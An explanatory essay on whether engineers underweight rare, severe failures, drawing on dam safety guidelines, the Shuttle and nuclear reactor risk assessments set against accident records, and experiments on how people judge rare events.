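# Do engineers give improbable failures too little weight, and when is planning for the worst case justified?

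## What counts as underweighting a failure

Engineering risk assessment means working out how a technical system can fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, so that the people responsible can decide how much protection to buy. The hardest cases are failures that are both rare and severe, such as a dam breach or a reactor accident. Protection against them costs money every year, and in most years nothing happens. Critics have long suspected that engineers and managers take such failures too lightly. The usual reply is that the mistake becomes visible only after the accident, and that nobody could afford to guard against everything. Settling this dispute requires a definition of "too lightly".

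### The terms, applied to one dam

A *failure mode* is one particular way in which a system can fail. In an imaginary earth dam above a small town, a spillway gate can jam. Water seeping through the foundation can carry soil away until the dam collapses, which engineers call internal erosion. A flood too large for the spillway can run over the crest and erode the dam from the top. Each failure mode has a severity, which is the harm it would do in money or lives, and a probability. Engineers state the probability per year for a structure that is always exposed to hazards, and per use for equipment that is mostly idle. A standby pump that fails on one start in 100, and that operators need twice a year, will fail about once in 50 years.

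Multiplying probability by severity gives the *expected loss*. With invented figures for the dam:

| Failure mode | Probability per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate jams | 1 in 50 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Internal erosion breaches the dam | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | $50,000 |
| Flood overtops the dam | 1 in 100,000 | $2 billion | $20,000 |

Of the $74,000 total, $70,000 comes from events that nobody now working at the dam is likely to see. That $70,000 is the *tail risk*, the part of the expected loss that comes from rare, very large events.

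Real owners do the same sum. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) explain how that US federal agency judges the 360 dams and dikes in its care whose failure would do serious harm. An analysis team writes each failure mode as a story. The reservoir rises, seepage scours soil along the foundation, cavities join up, repair crews fail to stop the leak, the crest gives way. The team then estimates the probability of the opening event, and of each later step given the steps before it, and multiplies them:

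P(failure) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁ … Eₙ₋₁)

Multiplying each failure mode's annual probability by the number of deaths it would likely cause, then adding the results, gives expected deaths per year. The agency sees a growing case for action once a dam's failure probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year. If a breach would kill more than ten people, the threshold is lower, such as 1 in 100,000 for a hundred deaths, so that the expected loss at the threshold stays at one death per thousand years. The threshold never falls below 1 in a million.

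Three more terms describe what planners do with such numbers. The *design basis* is the most severe set of conditions that the system must withstand, such as a flood of a stated size. *Margin* is capacity beyond what the calculation requires, such as an extra metre of crest above the highest predicted water level. The *worst credible case* is the most severe scenario that planners consider plausible enough to plan for, perhaps the design flood arriving while one gate is jammed, but not a meteorite striking the crest. A Reclamation team must estimate a failure mode's probability unless it can argue convincingly that the mode is not credible, in which case it leaves the mode out of the sum.

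*Underweighting* a failure mode means giving it less influence on a decision than its probability and severity warrant. An owner can decline protection without underweighting the risk. One who refuses to spend $60,000 a year to remove the $50,000 erosion risk has weighed it and avoided over-engineering, which is protection that costs more than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Expected loss is only one standard for what a risk warrants. Another is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which ignores probability.

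### Omission, underestimation and underfunding

Suppose the imaginary dam fails by internal erosion, and an inquiry concludes that the planners did not take the danger seriously. This conclusion could refer to any of three mistakes.

The planners may never have listed internal erosion. An investigator can detect such an omission by comparing the list with the ways similar systems have actually failed. Tatalovich (1998) did this with Reclamation's early risk assessments in *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data*, a summer project for the agency. Earth dams 100 to 300 feet high and built after 1960 had historically suffered structural failure at a rate of about 6 in 10,000 per dam-year (one dam standing for one year), but none of the assessments he gathered for such dams included structural failure. He added that there may be good reasons for the omission at a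 particular dam.

People find it hard to notice what their own analysis omits. In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of causes, for a car that will not start. People who saw the whole diagram put 7.8 percent of breakdowns under "all other problems". For another group, the experimenters removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so "other" should have grown to 46.8 percent, but it grew only to 14 percent. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better, giving 21.5 percent when the figure should have been 44.1. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), a follow-up experiment, traced the shortfall partly to availability, meaning that people judge likelihood by what comes easily to mind, and partly to uncertainty about which category a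 cause belongs in. A catalogue of past failures helps to fill such gaps, as does a second team that has not seen the first team's diagram. More careful arithmetic does not, because an omitted failure mode has no number to correct.

Underestimation is a different mistake, in which planners list a failure but set its probability or consequences too low. They might put the chance of internal erosion at 1 in a million when it is 1 in 10,000, or expect a flood to cover a field when it would cover a town. An investigator can't detect this from a single dam and has to compare predictions with outcomes across many similar systems. The remedy is better data and an outside check on the estimates. A larger safety budget would do little by itself, because planners relying on the faulty estimate would still spend the money elsewhere.

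In the remaining case, the planners estimate the risk correctly but still give it too little money or attention. The evidence is in budgets and meeting minutes, which let us compare what the planners believed with what they did. Since their estimates are already good, the remedy has to change incentives or spending rules. Underfunding is hard to prove, however, because there can be a good reason to delay work on a dam that looks dangerous. In theory the Bureau of Reclamation puts its highest-risk dams first, but it doesn't rank them by calculated risk alone, because different teams' estimates are not fully consistent. Where confidence in an estimate is low, it pays for further study before construction. A fair case for underfunding would have to show that the same money would have reduced risk more if spent on the neglected failure mode.

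### What a disaster proves

If 10,000 dams each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in any year, and every planner knew this exactly, one dam would still fail per year on average. If the failures were independent, about 37 percent of years would pass without any, and about 26 percent would bring two or more. An inquiry after each failure would find that somebody had considered the possibility and correctly judged it extremely unlikely. *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (Normand, 2023) counts more than 91,000 dams in the US national inventory, and at the same rate about nine of them would fail each year.

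The outcome is still useful evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for handling outcomes haphazardly when they could treat them as evidence about the earlier probability and the quality of the decision. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 dams in the example actually have a 1-in-100 annual chance of failure but are mislabelled as 1 in 10,000. Those 100 dams produce about one failure a year, as do the 9,900 sound ones combined. A given dam therefore has a 1 percent chance of being mislabelled before anything happens, and about a 50 percent chance once it has failed. That increase is a strong reason to examine the files, though the planners are still about as likely to have been right as wrong.

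People who know the outcome tend to go further than this, a tendency that psychologists call *hindsight bias*. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975). He gave people short accounts of obscure historical events and clinical cases, each with four possible outcomes, and told some of them which outcome had occurred. The outcome they were told was often false. In all 24 comparisons, being told that an outcome had happened raised people's estimates of how probable it had been beforehand, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was proportionally larger for unlikely outcomes, which is a problem for anyone investigating rare failures. People were also largely unaware of the shift. Replication results are mixed, with one success, which had 890 participants, and two failures listed in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an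 entry in a database of replications. Disasters may be especially prone to the effect. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, cite an earlier study of Wikipedia articles that found it only for disasters.

In an experiment closer to engineering, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could pay a bridge operator $100,000 each winter to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. The precaution was worth buying only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Of the students who acted as a planning committee before any flood, 24 percent would have hired the operator, while 57 percent of those who acted as jurors after a flood held the city liable for not hiring one. A judge's warning about hindsight made almost no difference. Part of the gap may come from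 the setting, since a trial invites blame in a way that a committee hearing does not.

The experiment cannot show which group was right. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge, and one witness remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years. A careful reader could put the risk above or below 10 percent. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may also make the opposite error, a "foresight bias" in which they assume that what has not happened will not happen. If this bias exists, the jurors were closer to the truth than the committee.

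Another weakness of accident reports is that they leave out dismissed warnings that no accident followed. Suppose an investigator reads 20 reports and finds a dismissed warning in every one. She has learned how often a dismissal comes before an accident, but to judge underweighting she needs to know how often an accident follows a dismissal. If planners at 10,000 dams each set aside ten unlikely scenarios and one of the 100,000 comes true in a year, the other 99,999 lead to no inquiry or report. Some of those dismissals were sound and others were lucky, but hardly anybody goes back to find out which.

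### What a clean record proves

The opposite inference, from no failures to no danger, is just as weak, and here statisticians can say how weak. Suppose a pump fails at each start with probability *p*, independently of other starts. The chance of *n* clean starts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

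By the *rule of three*, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure probability *p* is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no complications in their series of operations, and gave it as valid above 30 trials. For a pump that has started 100 times without a failure, the limit is about 3 percent. A pump that fails on average once in 100 starts would complete 100 starts without a failure more than a third of the time.

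Large technical systems rarely build up enough trials to show that failure is very improbable. By Tatalovich's count, Reclamation's ten rockfill dams had stood for 507 dam-years without a failure. By the rule of three, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent a year, about 60 times the agency's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Across the western United States, rockfill dams had failed 17 times in 7,522 dam-years, and at that rate a group of dams would get through 507 dam-years without a failure about one time in three. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 from a clean record alone would take 30,000 dam-years. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, discusses claims that a safety-critical program will fail less than once in a billion hours. Supporting such a claim the same way would take about 340,000 years of operation.

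All of this assumes that the trials are independent and were run under the conditions that matter, so a hundred starts in mild weather are weak evidence about a start in a flood.

The figure 3/*n* is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that analysts who use the upper limit in later decisions to be cautious can make those decisions worse, and urges them to use all the information they have, including what they knew before the trials began. A new dam with ten years without a failure, for instance, has an upper limit of about 30 percent a year. An owner who read that as an estimate would move money from the most dangerous dams to the ones with the shortest records.

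### What a consistent error would look like

If neither one disaster nor a quiet decade can show whether engineers underweighted a failure, the evidence has to come from many systems. Adding up their predicted probabilities of failure gives the expected number of failures, which can be compared with the number observed. If one failure was expected, observing two is weak evidence of underweighting, since chance alone produces two or more about a quarter of the time. Observing thirty when ten were expected is much stronger evidence, because sound estimates would give that result less than once in a million times. To support the claim that engineers *systematically* underweight rare failures, the estimates would also have to be too low across different teams and kinds of system.

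Strigini describes the same standard for individuals. A forecaster is well calibrated if 90 percent of the statements she makes with 90 percent confidence turn out true. Learning to do this takes many predictions with known outcomes, and rare failures provide almost none. He sensibly concludes that an expert who doubts that a system will be extremely reliable deserves more trust than one who vouches for it, because the doubter has probably seen projects fall short.

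Tatalovich sorted the failure modes in Reclamation's assessments into seven groups and compared the average estimate for each with the historical failure rate. The teams' estimates were above the historical rate for four groups (foundation, structural, spillway and earthquake failures) and below it for three (overtopping, sliding, and piping, which is another name for internal erosion). The estimate for foundation failures was about 70 times the historical rate, and the estimate for sliding was about a tenth of it. Much of the discrepancy disappeared when he removed a few extreme estimates. On these figures, the teams made large errors with no common direction. But the historical rates were also unreliable. The rate for sliding corresponds to roughly two failures in the whole western record, so one more would have raised it by half.

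## Predicted and observed failure rates

Some of the Bureau of Reclamation's estimates for its dams were too high and others were too low. Spaceflight and nuclear power allow a stricter test, because people in both fields estimated the probability of losing a whole system, and enough accidents followed to check those estimates.

### How an assessment reaches its total

Most formal predictions of failure rates come from *probabilistic risk assessment*, which lists the accident sequences that could destroy a system and adds up their probabilities. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the framework to a 1967 proposal. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first to use the framework in full.

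Analysts begin with a disturbance, such as a broken cooling pipe, a fire or an earthquake. For each one they draw an event tree, which forks wherever a safeguard might work or fail. A fault tree then traces the failure of each safeguard down to pumps, valves and switches, which fail often enough for operating records to supply a rate. Every path that ends in disaster is one accident sequence. Its probability is a product, as in the dam calculation, and the total is a sum over the sequences S₁ to Sₘ:

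P(disaster) ≈ P(S₁) + P(S₂) + … + P(Sₘ)

Adding the probabilities of accident sequences approximates the total risk well when the sequences are rare and seldom coincide. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing outside power, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that its backup generators then fail. That sequence contributes 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, and if pipe breaks contribute another 2 in 100,000, the total is 3 in 100,000. If the analysts didn't consider that an operator might misread a gauge and switch off a working pump, they have in effect given that accident zero probability. If its chance is really 1 in 10,000, the true risk is 13 in 100,000, more than four times the calculated one, even if they estimated everything else correctly.

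According to the NRC's guide, analysts leave out accident sequences they consider unimportant and can't include ones nobody has thought of. Their published uncertainty ranges don't usually account for these omissions. In most of the older reactor studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the top of the range was at least about ten times the bottom, but that spread mainly reflected uncertainty about component failure rates.

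Multiplying probabilities can also give wrong estimates. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. This calculation is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the Fukushima plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion. Such a loss is called a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Analysts can list such an event separately, but only if they think of it.

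Siu and colleagues object to calling any of this prediction. They argue that an assessment gives odds, as for a roll of two dice, and that an unlikely roll does not prove the odds wrong. This is a fair reply to critics who cite a single accident, but a long run of flights or reactor-years can still test the odds. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues describe a more modest purpose, to show managers which risks matter most. A ranking can be useful even when the total is wrong, though any failure the assessment omits will be missing from both.

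### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates at NASA, the US space agency, of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

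NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The last column below shows how likely a record at least that bad would be under each estimate, assuming the same risk on every flight. Most of the formal estimates come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. The Galileo figure comes from the history in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, by Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001).

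| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% to 0.009% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 | 90% |
| NASA managers, reported 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Working engineers, reported 1986 | about 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Study for the Galileo launch, late 1980s | 1 in 78 | 52% |
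| NASA's first in-house assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 28% |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 11% |
| Full assessments, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 65% to 44% |

The record makes the managers' figure untenable and the 1982 range hard to defend, but it isn't enough to determine which of the other estimates is best. Even a rate of 1 in 35, which implies almost four losses, would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The estimates also differ in scope. The Galileo study covered only the ascent, and the 1995 assessment, which gave a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230, left out some components and outside hazards.

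Using a single risk for all 135 flights is a simplification, because NASA kept changing the vehicle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses the Shuttle's latest risk model, which incorporated thirty years of flight experience, to estimate the risk of earlier flights given the design at the time. It puts the risk of the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12. A press account of the same NASA work, reposted on the space-history site collectSPACE, gives slightly higher risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the flight on which *Challenger* was lost.

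If those odds are right, NASA had about a 7 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, which it did. The people in charge saw those flights as proof of safety. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are consistent with a risk as high as about 12 percent per flight, which is worse than 1 in 10.

Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell during those flights. It dropped in steps, when NASA fixed problems that accidents had exposed, and it sometimes rose. In the late 1990s, a change in how workers applied insulating foam to the fuel tank caused more debris to strike the vehicle, which raised the total risk by about 80 percent, according to Benjamin and colleagues. The 1998 analysis, which gave the lowest of the later estimates, dates from about the same time.

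Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the risk just before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time, and that the ratio was about three before the 87th flight. They call the difference "unknown and underappreciated" risk and suggest that safety targets include a margin for it.

Neither ratio compares a real forecast with an outcome. To approximate one, a co-author went back to the retrospective model and changed the probabilities of the booster failure that destroyed *Challenger* and the debris strike that destroyed *Columbia*. He replaced the high early values with the low ones that the model gave after NASA had dealt with both problems. This assumes that an analyst who had seen neither accident would have given them similarly low probabilities, which seems reasonable but can't be tested directly. It implies that an estimate made at the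 time would have been about 1 in 50, close to the 1 in 35 that Weatherwax actually reached in 1983.

Weatherwax and others who arrived at high failure rates drew more heavily on failure data than the Wiggins analysts had. The officer responsible for range safety told Feynman's commission that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman allowed for early design errors, which brought the figure to perhaps 1 in 50, and thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100. He doubted anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the day.

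NASA knew about such data and set it aside. Jones's paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes an early study in which rocket boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers complained of an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that NASA required outside analysts to treat the opinions of NASA experts as data, including a booster failure rate of 1 in 100,000 that no formal analysis supported. As a result, the analysts estimated a total risk of one loss in several thousand flights.

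At a congressional hearing after the accident, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, a federal safety panel defended an estimate of 1 in 1,000 for booster failure, based on 1,903 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, replied that those launches were a poor guide to boosters with better designs and the extra safety margins of a crewed vehicle. This is a reasonable objection to using the historical rate unchanged, although the panel's estimate turned out to be too low. Silveira called NASA's own figure of 1 in 100,000 a "design objective", meaning a target for engineers, and nobody had shown that the boosters met it.

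### Reactor core melts

Reactors are a better test of the method, because the Reactor Safety Study was a full probabilistic risk assessment and most of the accidents came after it. The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). According to Benjamin and colleagues, the world's commercial reactors had three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2012: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or about four times the predicted rate.

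The predicted rate implies about 0.75 expected accidents and roughly a 4 percent chance of three or more. This is evidence against the estimate, but it's not overwhelming because there were so few accidents. Excluding Fukushima leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two was about 17 percent.

Benjamin and colleagues then compared each accident with the study's list. They blame Three Mile Island mainly on inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, which the study had not considered when it estimated how often emergency cooling would fail. Operators at Chernobyl took wrong actions of a kind that risk analysis did not cover at the time. Only Fukushima came from a known type of risk, and one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's figure. On this reading, the analysts estimated the listed risks correctly but erred by leaving others out. That is plausible,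 but a rate based on one accident could easily be several times too high or too low.

The same authors suggest that the risk was even higher early on, because the first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. I give this less weight, because ending a count soon after an accident inflates the estimated rate.

The comparison between predicted and observed rates depends on what counts as an accident. Raju counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years. The eight include two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, one at Greifswald in East Germany, and the three damaged Fukushima reactors, counted separately. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of eight or more independent accidents would be about 1 in 700,000. Counting Fukushima once leaves six accidents, and the chance of six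 or more would be about 1 in 7,000.

Raju says it is incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contribute to the years of operation. He is right if the aim is an average rate of damage per reactor. But the probability calculation assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three, so a single count is better there. The smaller accidents may not all be core melts in the sense the Reactor Safety Study meant. One of those at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel.

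Raju mainly challenged the much lower figures that manufacturers gave for newer designs. Areva claimed about one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse one in 2 million for its AP1000. Indian officials cited one in 10 million for Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju calculated that the worldwide record rules out the Kudankulam figure with near certainty, and that the figure remains untenable even with generous allowances for improving safety. Strictly, the record shows only that past reactors were not that safe. It counts against the new figures only to the extent that the new designs resemble the old ones, or that their analysts are likely to miss the same sorts of accident. Testing the new figures directly is impractical. By the rule of three, supporting the AP1000 figure would take about 6 million reactor-years without core damage.

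Siu and colleagues wrote their guide partly to answer critics who, after Fukushima, estimated accident rates by counting past accidents. The estimates collected in the guide used three to eleven events and ranged from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues argue that all of these estimates treat reactors as interchangeable, even though designs and sites differ and owners changed their plants after each accident. Recent assessments of 61 US reactors, for example, range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with an average of 1 in 20,000.

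That average happens to match the Reactor Safety Study's figure, although the older study did not quantify some hazards that the newer ones include. US reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years with one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island. At a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident was about 17 percent, so the American record alone is consistent with the assessments, but also with a risk five times higher.

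The NRC's objection to pooling is sound when the question is how safe one plant is. It is a weaker defense of the general claim that such assessments are accurate, because that claim covers many plants and can be tested on many plants. Siu and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a large gap between accident counts and calculated risks should prompt analysts to re-examine their practices. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette as finding that statistical studies "almost universally" show these assessments greatly underestimating accidents. Many such studies draw on the same few accidents, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

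In 1978, after a critical review, the NRC itself said it did not regard the Reactor Safety Study's estimates of overall accident risk as reliable. Yet the study had corrected a worse mistake, because according to *Nuclear Safety*, an engineering text, people in the field had until then implicitly assumed a core-melt risk lower than the study's 1 in 20,000. With about 500 reactors, that rate meant one core melt worldwide every 40 years.

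### Early launches of new rockets

Rockets fail far more often than reactors. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times by 1999, and 21 of their first 75 launches, five from each system, failed (28 percent). Over all launches of the 19 systems, 251 of 3,665 failed (6.8 percent).

It is tempting to read this as another fourfold underestimate. But most of these programmes never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so there was no prediction to fail. The drop shows learning. Engineers launched a rocket, found out what broke and fixed it. By the authors' fit, the failure probability after *n* flights followed roughly

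P(*n*) = P(0) × e^(−0.018*n*)

which halves the risk about every 40 flights. They fitted the same curve to the Shuttle, though that sits badly with Hamlin's finding that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps and barely moved in the first 25 flights.

For three rockets, they also separated known risk from unknown or underappreciated risk. Initially, the total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers developed in haste during the Cold War. It was about three times the known risk for the American Atlas and roughly equal to it for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an existing rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. The exact ratios are uncertain, since other analysts of the same launches arrived at very different early failure rates. But the order of the three rockets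 makes sense, and it suggests that risk calculations deserve the least trust when a design is new and its builders are in a hurry.

### Estimates that were accurate or too high

NASA's worst forecast before the Shuttle was too pessimistic. Jones recounts that a risk assessment during the Apollo programme gave a less than 5 percent chance of success. The administrator feared that the number would do irreparable harm, and NASA stopped the work. Apollo then landed crews on the Moon in six of seven attempts and lost nobody in space. If each attempt had only a 5 percent chance, the probability of at least six landings in seven attempts would be about one in ten million. This forecast fit the record even worse than the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 did.

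Paté-Cornell and Dillon attribute the error to analysts entering a deliberately pessimistic failure rate for each subsystem, because the pessimism compounded across many subsystems. If a rocket has 100 parts that must all work, and each really fails once in 1,000 flights, the rocket succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If a cautious analyst enters 1 in 100 for every part, the calculated chance of success drops to 37 percent. Jones also suggests that fear of the risk made Apollo's engineers extraordinarily careful after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad. If so, the estimate was partly a warning that people heeded, and the outcome is not a clean test of its accuracy.

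Silveira told Congress that the Apollo results had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", and he gave this as a reason to distrust calculations about the Shuttle. The overestimate of Apollo's risk had discredited a method that might have shown that the Shuttle's risk was being underestimated.

When the NRC compared the component failure rates used in nuclear reactor assessments with operating experience, the two generally agreed. For whole safety systems, estimates from assessments were reasonably consistent with those from operating data for four of the five types compared, and there was too little experience to judge the fifth. Early analysts had used expert judgment to estimate how often accident-starting disturbances would occur, and those estimates turned out to be too high. Engineers get regular feedback on pumps, valves and power cuts but almost none on core melts, and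 accurate component failure rates don't guarantee that an assessment includes every possible accident sequence.

### Engineers, managers or the method

The clearest comparison is for the Shuttle just before the *Challenger* accident. Hamlin retrospectively put the risk at about 1 in 10. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment would have put it at about 1 in 50. In Feynman's account, the engineers put it at 1 in 100 and the managers at 1 in 100,000. Compared with Hamlin's figure, the detailed assessment would have been too low by a factor of five, the engineers' estimate by a factor of ten and the managers' by a factor of ten thousand.

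The managers made a different kind of error, because they had failure records and chose not to use them. *Earthbound* (2003) quotes Feynman wondering whether they wanted to assure the government of success and keep the money coming. Jones also notes that the Shuttle was politically weak and that its supporters had oversold it.

Some engineers, as well as managers, gave optimistic estimates. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, about thirty times lower. An independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100, and management again said 1 in 100,000. The engines had suffered about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. Feynman guessed that the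 next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, which works out at 1 in 500 per engine for a 500-second flight. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but that doesn't show that Rocketdyne's estimate was right, because even a 1 percent risk per flight would leave about a one-in-four chance of that record.

The method also failed when NASA rated dangers it had listed too low, partly because earlier flights had survived them. Both accidents came from such dangers: cold could stop the booster's rubber seals from working, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the vehicle. More assessment might have helped, since pilot studies after 1986 found several important failure scenarios that NASA's earlier reviews had missed. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that an analysis of the heat-shield tiles in the early 1990s traced part of their risk to debris from the tank's insulation, about a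 decade before such debris destroyed *Columbia* by breaking a panel on the wing's leading edge.

After NASA adopted the method, its estimates of total risk also came closer to the observed loss rate. The 1995 estimate of 1 in 131 implies 0.8 losses over the 110 flights after *Challenger*, and there was one. The estimate fits far better than the managers' figure, though a single loss would also be unsurprising if the true risk were half or twice as high.

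None of this yet supports a claim about engineers in general. Analysts checked the Shuttle and the reactors because both had famous accidents, and systems chosen for that reason will tend to show higher failure rates than were estimated. A fairer sample would start with a set of estimates and follow every system they covered. The US reactor assessments of the mid-1990s come close to this. Together they implied about one core-damage accident per century for a fleet of 100 reactors, and none had occurred by 2016. The chance of twenty years without an accident was about 82 percent if the assessments were right, and still 37 percent if the true risk was five times higher.

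## Experiments on how people judge rare failures

The Shuttle and reactor records contain many bad estimates, but it is hard to tell how much of the error came from individual judgment and how much from politics, tight budgets and missing data. Experiments can separate these influences because the experimenters set the true odds, decide how each person learns about them, and observe what the person chooses. The results seem to conflict. People who read the odds of a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn the odds by trial tend to choose as if it were less likely.

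The overweighting of small stated odds is part of *prospect theory*, an account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. This overweighting helps explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Engineers who behaved this way would buy too much protection against rare failures. Researchers infer the weight from people's choices, so it can differ from the odds people believe. Someone who knows that a pump fails once in 100 starts can still choose as if it failed once in 30, or once in 300.

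### Reading the odds and sampling them

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared two groups of 50 students at the Technion in Israel. One group read the payoffs and odds on a screen. The other saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one random payoff per press, before choosing a button to play for real money. Each student faced three of six problems. Four of the six appear below, with payoffs in points worth two cents each.

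| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The problem involving losses most resembles buying protection. Paying 3 removes an expected loss of 3.2, so the protection is just worth its price. Among students who read the odds, 64 percent paid, compared with 28 percent of those who sampled. Across all six problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the samplers underweighted rare outcomes, though one difference was not statistically significant. The options were nearly equal in value, so students lost very little money by choosing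 badly. Choices this close can reveal small shifts in weight, but they are poor evidence of how people would make decisions about a dam.

Much of the difference came from students stopping early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem. In the problem where one button gave a 10 percent chance of winning 32, the median student tried that button seven times, and 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. Overall, 78 percent of samplers saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. When the rare event was a prize, 58 percent of those who saw it at least as often as expected took the gamble, compared with 23 percent of those who saw it less often.

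The same arithmetic applies to equipment. A failure with a 1-in-100 chance per trial stays unseen in 20 trials with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Suppose 100 operators each run 20 trials of a system with a 1-in-100 chance of failure per trial. About 82 of them will see no failure, 16 or 17 will see exactly one, and one or two will see more. A single failure in 20 trials makes the chance look like 1 in 20, five times its true value. If the operators pooled their records, their combined estimate would be right on average. If each judged only from their own trials, most would underestimate the risk and a few would greatly overestimate it. For a failure with a 1-in-10,000 chance, 99.8 percent of operators would see nothing in 20 trials.

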